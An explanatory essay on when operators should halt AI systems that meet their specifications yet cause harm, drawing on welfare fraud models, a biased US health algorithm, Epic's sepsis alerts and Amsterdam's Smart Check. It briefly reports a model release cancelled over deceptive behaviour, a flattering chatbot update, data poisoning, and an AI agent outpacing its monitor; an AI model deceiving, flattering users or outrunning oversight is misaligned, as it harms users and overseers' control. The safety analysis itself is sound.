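# When to halt an AI system that meets its specification but causes harm in use

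## What it means to halt a system that passes its tests

Organisations use AI systems to screen benefit claims, warn nurses about patients who are getting worse, trade shares and answer questions from the public. Before such a system goes into use, somebody normally checks it against a specification, which is a set of stated criteria such as a minimum test score, a list of written requirements or the rules in a law. A system is compliant if it meets the specification under which its owners approved it. Compliance gives people a reason to expect good behaviour, but a compliant system can still treat people in ways that nobody should accept once it is in use. Whoever runs it must then decide whether to stop it, even though it meets its specification.

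The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers this situation in an article that the European Commission's *Article 82* page titles "Compliant AI systems which present a risk". The article applies to "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for AI in sensitive uses and in certain regulated products. If a national authority finds that such a system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the operator to remove the risk. A repair may be enough, and the article contains no test for when a system has to stop.

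### What counts as a specification

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes specification as the task of conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. Such a system learns its behaviour from patterns in data rather than following rules a programmer wrote. It is easy to ask for the pictures that contain a traffic light, but many other tasks are much harder to state precisely. For those, Rudner and Toner distinguish the "ideal specification", which is everything the designer wants, from the "design specification" that goes into the system. In their example, a designer wants a robot to move a mug to a new place on time without breaking anything. The robot's formula might reward it for keeping a certain distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. This formula is close to what the designer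 wants but not identical to it, and people can check only the formula.

In machine learning, people most often check a system by its score on test data. Developers set aside examples whose right answers they know, run the model on them and count how often it is right. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. Much of the rest of the specification is never written down. Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that developers define a machine learning system's specification indirectly, by choosing a data set and a training objective. They then ask what anyone checks the system against when there is no explicit specification.

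In the older approach, an engineer or a buyer writes down requirements for the system, and a tester checks each one. Some requirements specify the output for a given input, for example that every claim above a certain sum goes to a supervisor. Others restrict the method, for example that the program may not use an applicant's nationality in its calculation.

A specification can also be set by law. The AI Act requires a "conformity assessment", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. Technical standards are to supply the detail, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to conform, according to the Commission. The two European bodies responsible for the standards, CEN and CENELEC, missed their deadline of August 2025. Under amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, the requirements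 apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU product law already covers. Until then, a claim that a European AI system is compliant will mostly rest on test scores, contracts or older law.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the system, as specified, does what its users and the people it affects need. IEEE's *System Verification And Validation* repeats the usual formula that verification checks whether engineers built the system correctly and validation checks whether they built the correct system. A system that meets its specification but causes harm has passed verification, but either nobody validated it or the validation missed something.

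It matters whose needs validation considers. The engineering body IEEE describes the purpose of its standard 1012, the main one in this field, as finding out whether a product conforms to requirements and whether it "satisfies its intended use and user needs". In a welfare office, the user is the caseworker and the applicant never touches the system, so on a narrow reading a team could complete its validation without considering any applicants. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adopts a definition from the standards organisation ISO that has the same weakness, since it refers only to the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". Kroll and Berzins set a wider aim, requiring validation to establish that the specification captures the goals and intentions of the system's stakeholders, a term that can include the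 people the system affects.

In machine learning, "validation data" means the examples developers use to evaluate and tune a model during development, and the term has the same meaning on the European Commission's page of legal definitions. Good results on validation data are therefore no evidence that anyone has validated the system in the sense used here.

### An invented example: 10,000 benefit applications

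Suppose a welfare office receives 10,000 applications for a benefit, of which 700 contain errors. The office buys a model that flags applications for investigation. The specification requires the model to flag at least 80% of the applications with errors and at most 5% of the correct ones. The model just meets both requirements, flagging 560 of the 700 applications with errors and 465 of the 9,300 correct ones.

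| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Correct applications | 465 | 8,835 | 9,300 |
| Total | 1,025 | 8,975 | 10,000 |

Verification ends there. An engineer counts the 560 and the 465, compares them with the limits and signs off.

Neither line of the specification covers whether it is acceptable to investigate the 465. If an investigation means that a clerk spends ten minutes rereading the file and the applicant never hears of it, few people would object. If it means that the office stops the payment for three months and sends an inspector to the applicant's home, then 465 people who filled in the form correctly may be unable to pay their rent. The model and its scores are the same in both cases. Only the office's response to a flag differs, and no amount of test data would show that response.

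The specification also doesn't limit how many of the 465 wrong flags can fall on one group. If 1,000 of the correct applications come from people born abroad, and 300 of the wrong flags fall on them, their rate of wrong flags is 30%, while the rate for the other 8,300 correct applicants is about 2%. The overall rate is still 5%, so the model still meets the specification.

Of the 1,025 flagged applications, 465, or about 45%, contain no errors. That share depends on how many of all the applications contain errors, even if the model stays the same. In a year when only 100 of the 10,000 applications contained errors, the same two rates would produce 80 correct flags and 495 wrong ones. An inspector who treats a flag as proof of an error would be wrong about 45% of the time in the first year and about 86% of the time in the second, even though the model meets its specification in both.

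The 5% in the contract reflects somebody's decision about a rate, and NIST advises that human judgement should decide which metrics to use and where exactly the thresholds lie. The office could therefore argue that it settled all this when it wrote the figure into the contract, since it knew that 5% of 9,300 is 465. That argument is only partly right, because the people who chose the rate may have known nothing about stopped payments and may have assumed that the wrong flags would spread evenly.

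A stronger reply is that the office should write a better specification. It could cap the rate of wrong flags for each group and require that payments continue during an investigation. It should, and a system that then broke one of the new lines would be non-compliant, which makes the argument for stopping it much shorter. I doubt that any list of lines would be complete, though, would be too personal a way to put a point that the literature makes on firmer grounds: 

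no practical data set can cover every event in the real world, as Kroll and Berzins point out, and Rudner and Toner warn that the most worrying faults in a specification are those that stay hidden in testing and appear only over long periods or at large scale.

### The operator and the halt

The operator is the organisation or person that runs a system and can change or stop it, which in the example is the welfare office. The nearest term in the AI Act is "deployer", a body that uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act also uses the word "operator", but the European Commission's definitions extend it to manufacturers, importers and distributors. The power to change a system and the power to stop it may lie with different organisations. The welfare office can stop acting on flags immediately, but it may need the company that sold the model to change it.

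A halt is any deliberate interruption of a system's use, from switching off one function to permanent withdrawal. The welfare office, for example, might stop sending flags for one type of benefit, suspend the model for a month, or scrap it. This range matches official guidance. NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook that accompanies the agency's risk framework, covers bypassing, disengaging and deactivating a system, in part or as a whole, temporarily or permanently. A system that has passed all its tests can still pose risks that exceed the organisation's tolerance or that nobody can reduce in time, and NIST lists both among the circumstances that may call for these steps.

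A halt differs from an override, in which a person replaces or cancels a system's decision or action. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, on human oversight, lists the two powers separately. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output in a particular situation, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. A caseworker who dismisses one wrong flag helps one applicant, but the other 464 applicants are still wrongly flagged.

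### Problems that look similar

Harm from a compliant system is easy to confuse with four other kinds of trouble, and each of them calls for a different response.

A system malfunctions when it fails to do what its specification requires. LIMSWiki's *Software verification and validation* uses the word the same way. If a faulty update left the welfare model finding only 300 of the 700 errors, its detection rate would be 43%, below the required 80%. The office could call the engineers without first debating what it owes to applicants.

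An attack comes from an outsider. NIST lists data poisoning, in which someone plants false examples in a model's training data, among the common concerns. If a gang did this to get its fraudulent claims past the model, the office would have a security problem and would start fixing it by shutting the gang out.

Misuse comes from the people who use the system. A caseworker might run a neighbour's details through the model out of curiosity, or a housing department might use the flags to choose whom to evict. The boundary is less clear here because, under the AI Act, providers are expected to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may well result from ordinary human behaviour. If nearly every inspector treats a flag as proof of fraud, it is hard to blame the inspectors alone.

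In the fourth case, a developer withholds a system because it failed its tests, so the problem is found before the public uses it. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) describes one example, in which OpenAI reportedly scrapped the model for not meeting safety standards.

When a system malfunctions or fails a test, the operator can point to a measurement outside its limit, and when someone attacks or misuses a system, the operator can stop that person instead of the system. An operator whose system meets its specification but causes harm can do neither, and may not know at first which kind of problem it has. A rise in complaints from applicants looks much the same whether the cause is a bad update or a model that works exactly as the contract requires.

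### Two ways to be wrong

An operator in this position can err by stopping a system that should have kept running (a wrongful halt) or by leaving one running that should have been stopped (a missed halt). These are errors in the operator's decision, separate from the model's 465 wrong flags and the 140 applications it overlooked.

The harm done by a wrongful halt depends on what replaces the system. Suppose the welfare office switches the model off and investigates 1,025 applications at random instead. Since 7% of all applications contain errors, it should expect to find about 72 with errors, compared with the 560 the model found. It would also investigate about 953 people whose applications were correct, more than twice as many as before. If investigators only reread the file without disturbing the applicant, the halt has made the office worse at finding errors without protecting anyone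 from harm. Kroll and Berzins argue more generally that doubts about trustworthiness can lead organisations to withdraw or bar systems from places where they would have been very valuable.

The longer an office delays a necessary halt, the more people the system harms. If the office processes 10,000 applications a month and each wrong flag stops a payment, in three months it will stop payment on 1,395 correct applications. The applicants harmed have no power to stop the model, and the office, which does, may see little in its own figures except errors found.

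An office that stops the model at the first complaint will sometimes stop a useful system unnecessarily. Waiting for proof usually makes that mistake less common, but people will sometimes lose their homes during the wait.

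## How a system can meet its specification and still do harm

How an operator should respond to a compliant system that causes harm depends partly on the cause, because the operator can fix some causes while the system keeps running but cannot fix others in time.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six ways in which harm came about in more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reports about harm involving AI. One of them, "integration harm", occurs when a system works as intended and nobody attacks or misuses it, but the setting in which an organisation has put it makes it harmful. Hoffmann suspects that the database underrepresents these cases because it relies on journalists, who prefer more spectacular ones. Hoffmann classes biased output separately, as a failure of the AI, but a biased system may still meet every criterion its owners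 set, as a widely used American health algorithm did.

### A proxy in place of the goal

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments with their regular doctor. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick the patients. In 2019, by industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one of the largest of these tools gave patients of a teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with their medical records and insurance claims. They compared 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black with 43,539 who described themselves as White.

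The tool used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them. Cost was therefore a proxy for the need for care. It was a reasonable choice, because sicker people cost more on the whole and the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

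By that standard the tool passed, for both groups. A score is "calibrated" across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. With R for the score and Y for the outcome, the condition is

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

where E stands for the average. If Y is the next year's cost, the condition roughly held at every level of risk. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If Y is health, the condition failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

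Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. A Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer patients' difficulty getting to a clinic, low trust in the health system and the way some doctors perceive Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts these costs accurately has to score a Black patient below an equally sick White one, so making it more accurate would not have closed the gap.

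To estimate how many people this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those the tool selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors had a say in enrolment but corrected very little of this gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who joined the programme. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

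After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients and got the same result. Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training method but changed the target from cost alone to an index combining cost and health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. When the study was published, they were planning further work on a better target for a future version of the product.

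Other researchers have since used the case to study biased targets in general. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of input data matters when the target is a poor proxy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method for comparing possible targets. It finds that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, is enough to identify the least biased one, so a hospital would not need a national data set to run such a check. Chatbot developers also depend on proxies, such as users' ratings of answers, which played a part in the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

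When the fault is a bad proxy, repair is usually better than a halt, provided somebody can measure the real goal. Here the data for a better target already existed, and the new target did only slightly worse by the old standard. Obermeyer and colleagues trained trial models on different targets and compared the 3% of patients each ranked highest. The patients chosen by a cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, and those chosen by a model of chronic conditions accounted for 12.1%, while the share of Black patients in the chosen group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. If a hospital had scrapped the tool, it would still have had to fill the places, and a clerk who sorted patients by last year's bills would have reproduced the same bias. While it waited for the new version, a hospital could have switched off only the automatic selection and asked doctors to choose patients by diagnosis.

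The harder problem was noticing that anything needed repair. Reports on how well the tool predicted cost would have looked fine indefinitely.

### A missing requirement

A specification can contain only sensible requirements and still lack one that matters. A well-documented example from aviation involved no AI, only fixed rules written by engineers. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died, a passenger and a pilot.

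An A320 slows down on the runway with the help of three devices. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce their lift, reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in flight could bring the aircraft down, so its control logic kept them locked until sensors indicated that it had landed. With the flaps fully extended, as they were at Warsaw, these rules applied:

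- The spoilers extended if a load of at least 6,300 kg compressed the shock absorber on each of the two main landing legs, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deployed only if the shock absorbers on both legs had compressed.
- The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which required the wheels on both legs to reach a set speed.

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They also leaned the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds the pilot tried to brake and called for reverse thrust, but neither worked. Once the left leg took its load, the spoilers and reversers started to work, and the wheel brakes followed about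 four seconds later. By then too little runway was left to stop on the wet surface. The aircraft left the end at 72 knots and struck an embankment 90 metres further on.

All the logic worked as its designers had specified. They had required it to keep the spoilers and reversers locked in flight, but had not required it to release them when an aircraft was rolling along the runway with its weight on one leg, and they gave the pilots no way to override the lock.

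The official investigators nevertheless blamed the crew first, because the tailwind was well above the 10-knot limit and the pilots could still have broken off the landing. They treated the braking logic as a contributing factor. This judgment affects the choice of remedy. If crews who respect the wind limits seldom encounter the gap in the logic, an airline can enforce those limits strictly and keep flying while the manufacturer works on the design. Regulators ground an aircraft when they see no restriction that would make flying it safe enough, as with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

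Adding the missing requirement also takes care, because it may conflict with an old one. A lower load threshold would release the spoilers sooner after an uneven landing, but a false signal could also release them more easily in the air. Engineers can at least find the condition in the written logic, change the number and work out the consequences, whereas a trained model may have no written condition to change.

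The same kind of omission occurs with AI. Hoffmann describes a scheduling system that Starbucks used to match employees' shifts to expected customer numbers. The company had designed it to cut costs and left out the staff's need for predictable hours. Workers received their schedules at short notice, and their weekly hours, and therefore their pay, varied widely. A partial halt would have been easy, since managers could have kept the customer forecasts and gone back to writing the schedules themselves until the system could guarantee a minimum notice period.

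### Conditions that change

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many US hospitals, sells a model that scans those records for signs of sepsis. The first version recalculated a score for every patient every 15 minutes and, at the recommended setting, alerted staff when the score reached 6.

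In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' report against the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020. They lined up the scores by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

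Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had a total of 10,159 patients and the model produced 953 alerts a day, with about 9% of patients triggering one. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, but alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363 a day, with 21% of patients triggering one. At the earlier rate, 6,634 patients would have triggered about 620 alerts a day.

The threshold stayed the same throughout, but hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Machine learning researchers use the term "dataset shift" for a decline in a model's performance after the cases it receives have changed. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear from their figures whether the extra alerts were wrong. They point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a short-staffed ward. In the first wave, more than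 a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 moved to intensive care or died, and the routines that followed a sepsis alert were mostly designed for bacterial infections. A correct alert is of little use if the nurse has no time to act on it or the prescribed response doesn't fit the disease.

Later studies raised doubts about the model in more ordinary times. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston during 2023. Version 1 of the model gave an alert in the six hours before onset in only 14.7% of the sepsis cases counted for that window. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers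 used to define sepsis.

The opinion article *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites research that may explain such late warnings. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but this fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe concludes that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicions. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023.

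Epic has since released a second version, and the evidence on it is mixed. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran it silently on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area and evaluated it with two methods. The usual method takes one score per stay, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had it, the highest of the whole stay. The second method, which is closer to what staff see, checks hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction. The measure was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The first method gave 0.86 and the second 0.62. When the researchers silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals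 do to reduce the burden on staff, the second figure fell to 0.53.

The number of false alerts for every true one also depends heavily on how researchers count:

| Model and setting | What counts as a true alert | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Houston, 2023 | Sepsis within six hours | 12 |
| Version 1, Houston, 2023 | Sepsis at any time in the visit | 2 |
| Version 2, Boston area, 2024 | One score per hospital stay | 6 |
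| Version 2, Boston area, 2024 | Sepsis within eight hours of a prediction | 24 |

Other hospitals have had better results with version 2. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study of 227,091 cases in four hospital systems, where the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.85 even when the researchers assessed individual predictions. Another team reached 0.84 after retraining the model on local data. The Boston study used the general version without local retraining. A hospital therefore can't use another hospital's figures, or the vendor's, to determine how many false alerts its own nurses will face.

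A change in conditions strengthens the case for quickly halting at least the affected function. The share of patients who triggered alerts rose from 11% to 15%, 21% and then 23% in successive weeks, so a threshold that engineers had adjusted one week might have been wrong the next. Michigan also had a fallback, since its nurses and doctors could look for sepsis themselves. The pause may have delayed treatment for some patients whom the model would have caught. Their number cannot be determined from the alert counts, but it was small if the Houston results also apply to Michigan. Those results would also be a reason to ask whether the alerts should come back at all once the conditions that led to the pause have passed.

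Conditions can also differ from the start when a system moves to a new place. Mirugwe describes software that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. It found 87% of cases in validation but only 60 to 80% in public clinics in northern India, partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer pictures. The operator there can improve the conditions by buying better cameras instead of changing the software.

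### Rare failures at large scale

Some failures are so rare that almost any specification would tolerate them. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerously wrong medical advice to one user in 100,000 each week. A developer that had set a limit of one in 10,000 would find its product ten times better than required. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. For a service of that size, the calculation is

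1,200,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 12,000 people a week.

At a service with 50,000 users, the same failure would turn up about once every two weeks.

Ordinary testing would probably miss a failure this rare. If the weekly chance of failure for each user is p, and the developer tests the system on n users for a week, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in 100,000 and 10,000 test users, that is about 90%. The developer would need roughly 300,000 test users who behave like real users for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A test on 10,000 users that finds no failures is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a weekly failure rate of up to about three in 10,000, or 360,000 people a week in a population of 1.2 billion.

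As with the welfare model's wrong flags, the harm may be concentrated in one group, and the average would not show this. If all 12,000 failures fell on the 1% of users who ask about medicines, the rate among them would be one in 1,000, ten times the developer's limit.

Harm can be hard to see even when it affects many people. *Turning Lemons into Reflux*, a guide to AI failures from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, notes that at large scale the pattern appears only in the collective harm and is hard to find by connecting individual cases. In one of its examples, navigation apps sent so many drivers through residential streets in Leonia, New Jersey, that the authorities began fining drivers $200 if their cars had no local tag. The apps had simply given each driver a faster route. Similarly, a person who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot has no way of knowing that 12,000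 others got it too.

The scale makes both a full halt and a repair difficult for an operator. Switching off the whole service would protect 12,000 people a week from this failure but take away a tool that 1.2 billion people use. A repair is hard to check before release, because a test too small to find the original failure is also too small to show that it is gone. The operator could instead halt one function, such as answers about drug doses, and then release the repaired version to 1% of users. Among those 12 million people, the old failure rate would produce about 120 cases a week, and a repair that halved it would leave about 60. The operator could detect that difference by looking for the failures itself. If it relied on complaints and only one person in 20 complained, it would be comparing about six complaints a week with three, a difference that could be due to chance.

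### Parts that work and a whole that doesn't

In 2016, Chicago's police began to use ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects gunfire. When it reported possible gunfire, the police sent officers to investigate. Over the next six years they made about 70 of these dispatches a day, twice as many as before, according to an evaluation that Hoffmann cites. Officers attending those reports were unavailable for emergency calls, so the police took longer to send officers to 911 calls, and the officers arrived later and were less likely to make an arrest. Neither a test of the microphones nor a check on whether officers followed up the alerts would have revealed these effects.

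Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has built a general account of accidents, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), around cases in which no component fails. Older methods of safety analysis look for a broken part and trace the damage that follows. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its people and organisations, and accidents as failures of control. In STAMP, every system has safety constraints, which are limits it must stay within. Controllers, such as a pilot, a computer or a regulator, keep it within them by issuing instructions and watching the results. Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation. An accident can happen because that picture is out of date, or because two controllers give instructions that are reasonable separately but dangerous together.

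System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is the method of hazard analysis that follows from it. It has four steps, which the invented welfare office with its fraud model can illustrate:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to them. One loss would be a family's eviction, and the corresponding hazard would be a stopped payment on a correct application.
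2. They draw the control structure, showing who instructs whom and what information comes back. Managers set the rules, the model flags applications, inspectors stop or restore payments, and applicants send in evidence.
3. They go through each instruction and ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to omit it, to give it at the wrong time or to keep it in force too long. An inspector might stop a payment before reading the file, or restore it weeks after the applicant has proved the claim.
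4. They work out how each of these could come about. Inspectors may treat a flag as proof because nobody ever tells them that about 45% of the flagged applications turn out to be correct.

Everything in this list can happen while the model meets its targets. The analysis also identifies a repair, which is to send inspectors the results of past investigations.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They turned it into prompts for people who run systems that contain AI, and tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They stress that each AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard. The prompts cover only a simple arrangement of controllers, without multiple AI agents or systems that modify themselves.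 The framework also does not settle whether to deploy a given system in the first place.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods to study a generic AI company that lets an AI agent write and change the company's internal code. They warn that if monitoring takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm and the agent works much faster, the agent and the monitor can both perform as specified while the alarm comes too late to prevent the damage. They also found that AI companies' published rules name someone with the authority to expand an AI system's deployment but nobody with the matching authority to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed their company from public documents, so real companies may have filled this gap internally. They also acknowledge that other analysts could draw the control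 structure differently and find different hazards.

The car industry has a standard for hazards that arise without a fault, ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which includes functions that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough for some situations, and misuse that the maker could have foreseen. For example, an emergency braking system whose sensors all work might mistake a metal bridge over the road for an obstacle and brake hard in fast traffic. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a car's electronics.

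Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For a known hazard, they can improve the function, limit the conditions in which it operates, or hand control back to the driver. They look for unknown hazards through testing and by monitoring cars already on the road. Limiting the conditions in which a function operates is a partial halt, so engineers in this industry already choose between repairing a function and restricting it as part of their normal work.

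When harm comes from how the parts of a system interact, the operator has to decide which connection to change or cut. Chicago's police could have kept the microphones running but stopped sending a car to every alert, for example by waiting for a 911 call from the same street. Finding the right change takes time, and a fast system may do all its damage before anyone has traced the cause. In the flash crash of 2010, automated trading helped send US share prices down and back up within minutes. The operator of such a system needs a way to stop it without first understanding the cause.

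## When an outcome counts as unacceptable

Before stopping a system, an operator has to decide that the harm is bad enough. There are at least four standards for making that decision:

- **A fixed limit.** The harm may not exceed a stated amount, whatever the benefits.
- **Comparison.** The system may not do more harm than whatever it replaced.
- **Fair distribution.** The harm may not fall much more heavily on one group than on another.
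- **Rights and laws.** Nobody may treat a person in certain ways, however good the results are on average.

The invented welfare office shows how they diverge. Its model wrongly flagged 465 applications, mostly from people born abroad. Suppose a rival model wrongly flags 800 of the 9,300 correct applications, spread evenly across applicants, and that under either model a flag stops the payment at once. Suppose also that the office has set a limit of 500 wrongly stopped payments, that its caseworkers used to wrongly stop 900, and that the law entitles every applicant to a hearing before a payment stops.

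| Standard | First model: 465 wrong flags, unevenly spread | Rival model: 800 wrong flags, evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 500 | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Comparison with the caseworkers' 900 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Equal rates for both groups | Unacceptable (30% against 2%) | Acceptable (8.6% for both) |
| A hearing before any payment stops | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

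Each standard has a weakness. A fixed limit is the easiest to apply, but somebody has to pick the number, and a low rate of harm can still mean many victims when many people use the system, as with the chatbot. Comparison with the old process sets a low bar for a system that replaced something terrible, and it requires figures that many organisations never collected. An office can satisfy fair distribution by harming more people, as the rival model does here. Rights protect each applicant, but an absolute right can block a system that would have spared many other people a worse outcome.

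### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Dutch officials had reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

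Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's old process for checking welfare applications. A caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model that would send fewer applicants to investigators, find errors in a larger share of the cases it sent and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

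The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the Smart Check model and had the city run tests on its data. The newsroom's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features and sent every application that scored above 0.56 for further investigation. The features included the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any bias in those investigations.

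### Three ways to count wrong flags

A false positive is an application that the model flags although it does not warrant investigation. Three common measures of fairness start from the number of false positives in a group and divide it by different totals:

- False positive share = false positives ÷ everyone in the group
- False positive rate = false positives ÷ those in the group who did not warrant investigation
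- False discovery rate = false positives ÷ those in the group whom the model flagged

Lighthouse Reports published these percentages for the city's original model. Converted to 1,000 applicants in each group, they come to roughly the following:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Did not warrant investigation | 530 | 403 |
| False positive share | 137 ÷ 1,000 = 13.7% | 177 ÷ 1,000 = 17.7% |
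| False positive rate | 137 ÷ 530 = 26% | 177 ÷ 403 = 44% |
| False discovery rate | 137 ÷ 346 = 40% | 177 ÷ 530 = 33% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first two measures, but against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. Officials had considered how needless investigations affect people, and they wanted each group to bear the same burden from them. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions more than their effect on vulnerable groups.

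The figures in the table show that two groups can have equal false positive shares even if applicants who did nothing wrong are more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 people in each group, the city would have met its target exactly. But only 403 of the non-Dutch applicants had applications that did not warrant investigation, so their false positive rate would have been 137 ÷ 403, or 34%, compared with 26% for the Dutch.

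### Why the measures conflict

Let *s* be the share of a group that the model flags and *p* the share whose applications truly warrant investigation. There are two ways to calculate the false positive share, and they must give the same answer:

*s* × false discovery rate = (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

If a model makes some wrong flags, and two groups have the same *s*, false discovery rate and false positive rate, then 1 − *p* must also be the same for both. Groups that differ in *p* must therefore differ on at least one of the other three quantities. In the figures above, *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, so retraining could not have made all three equal across the two groups while the model still made wrong flags.

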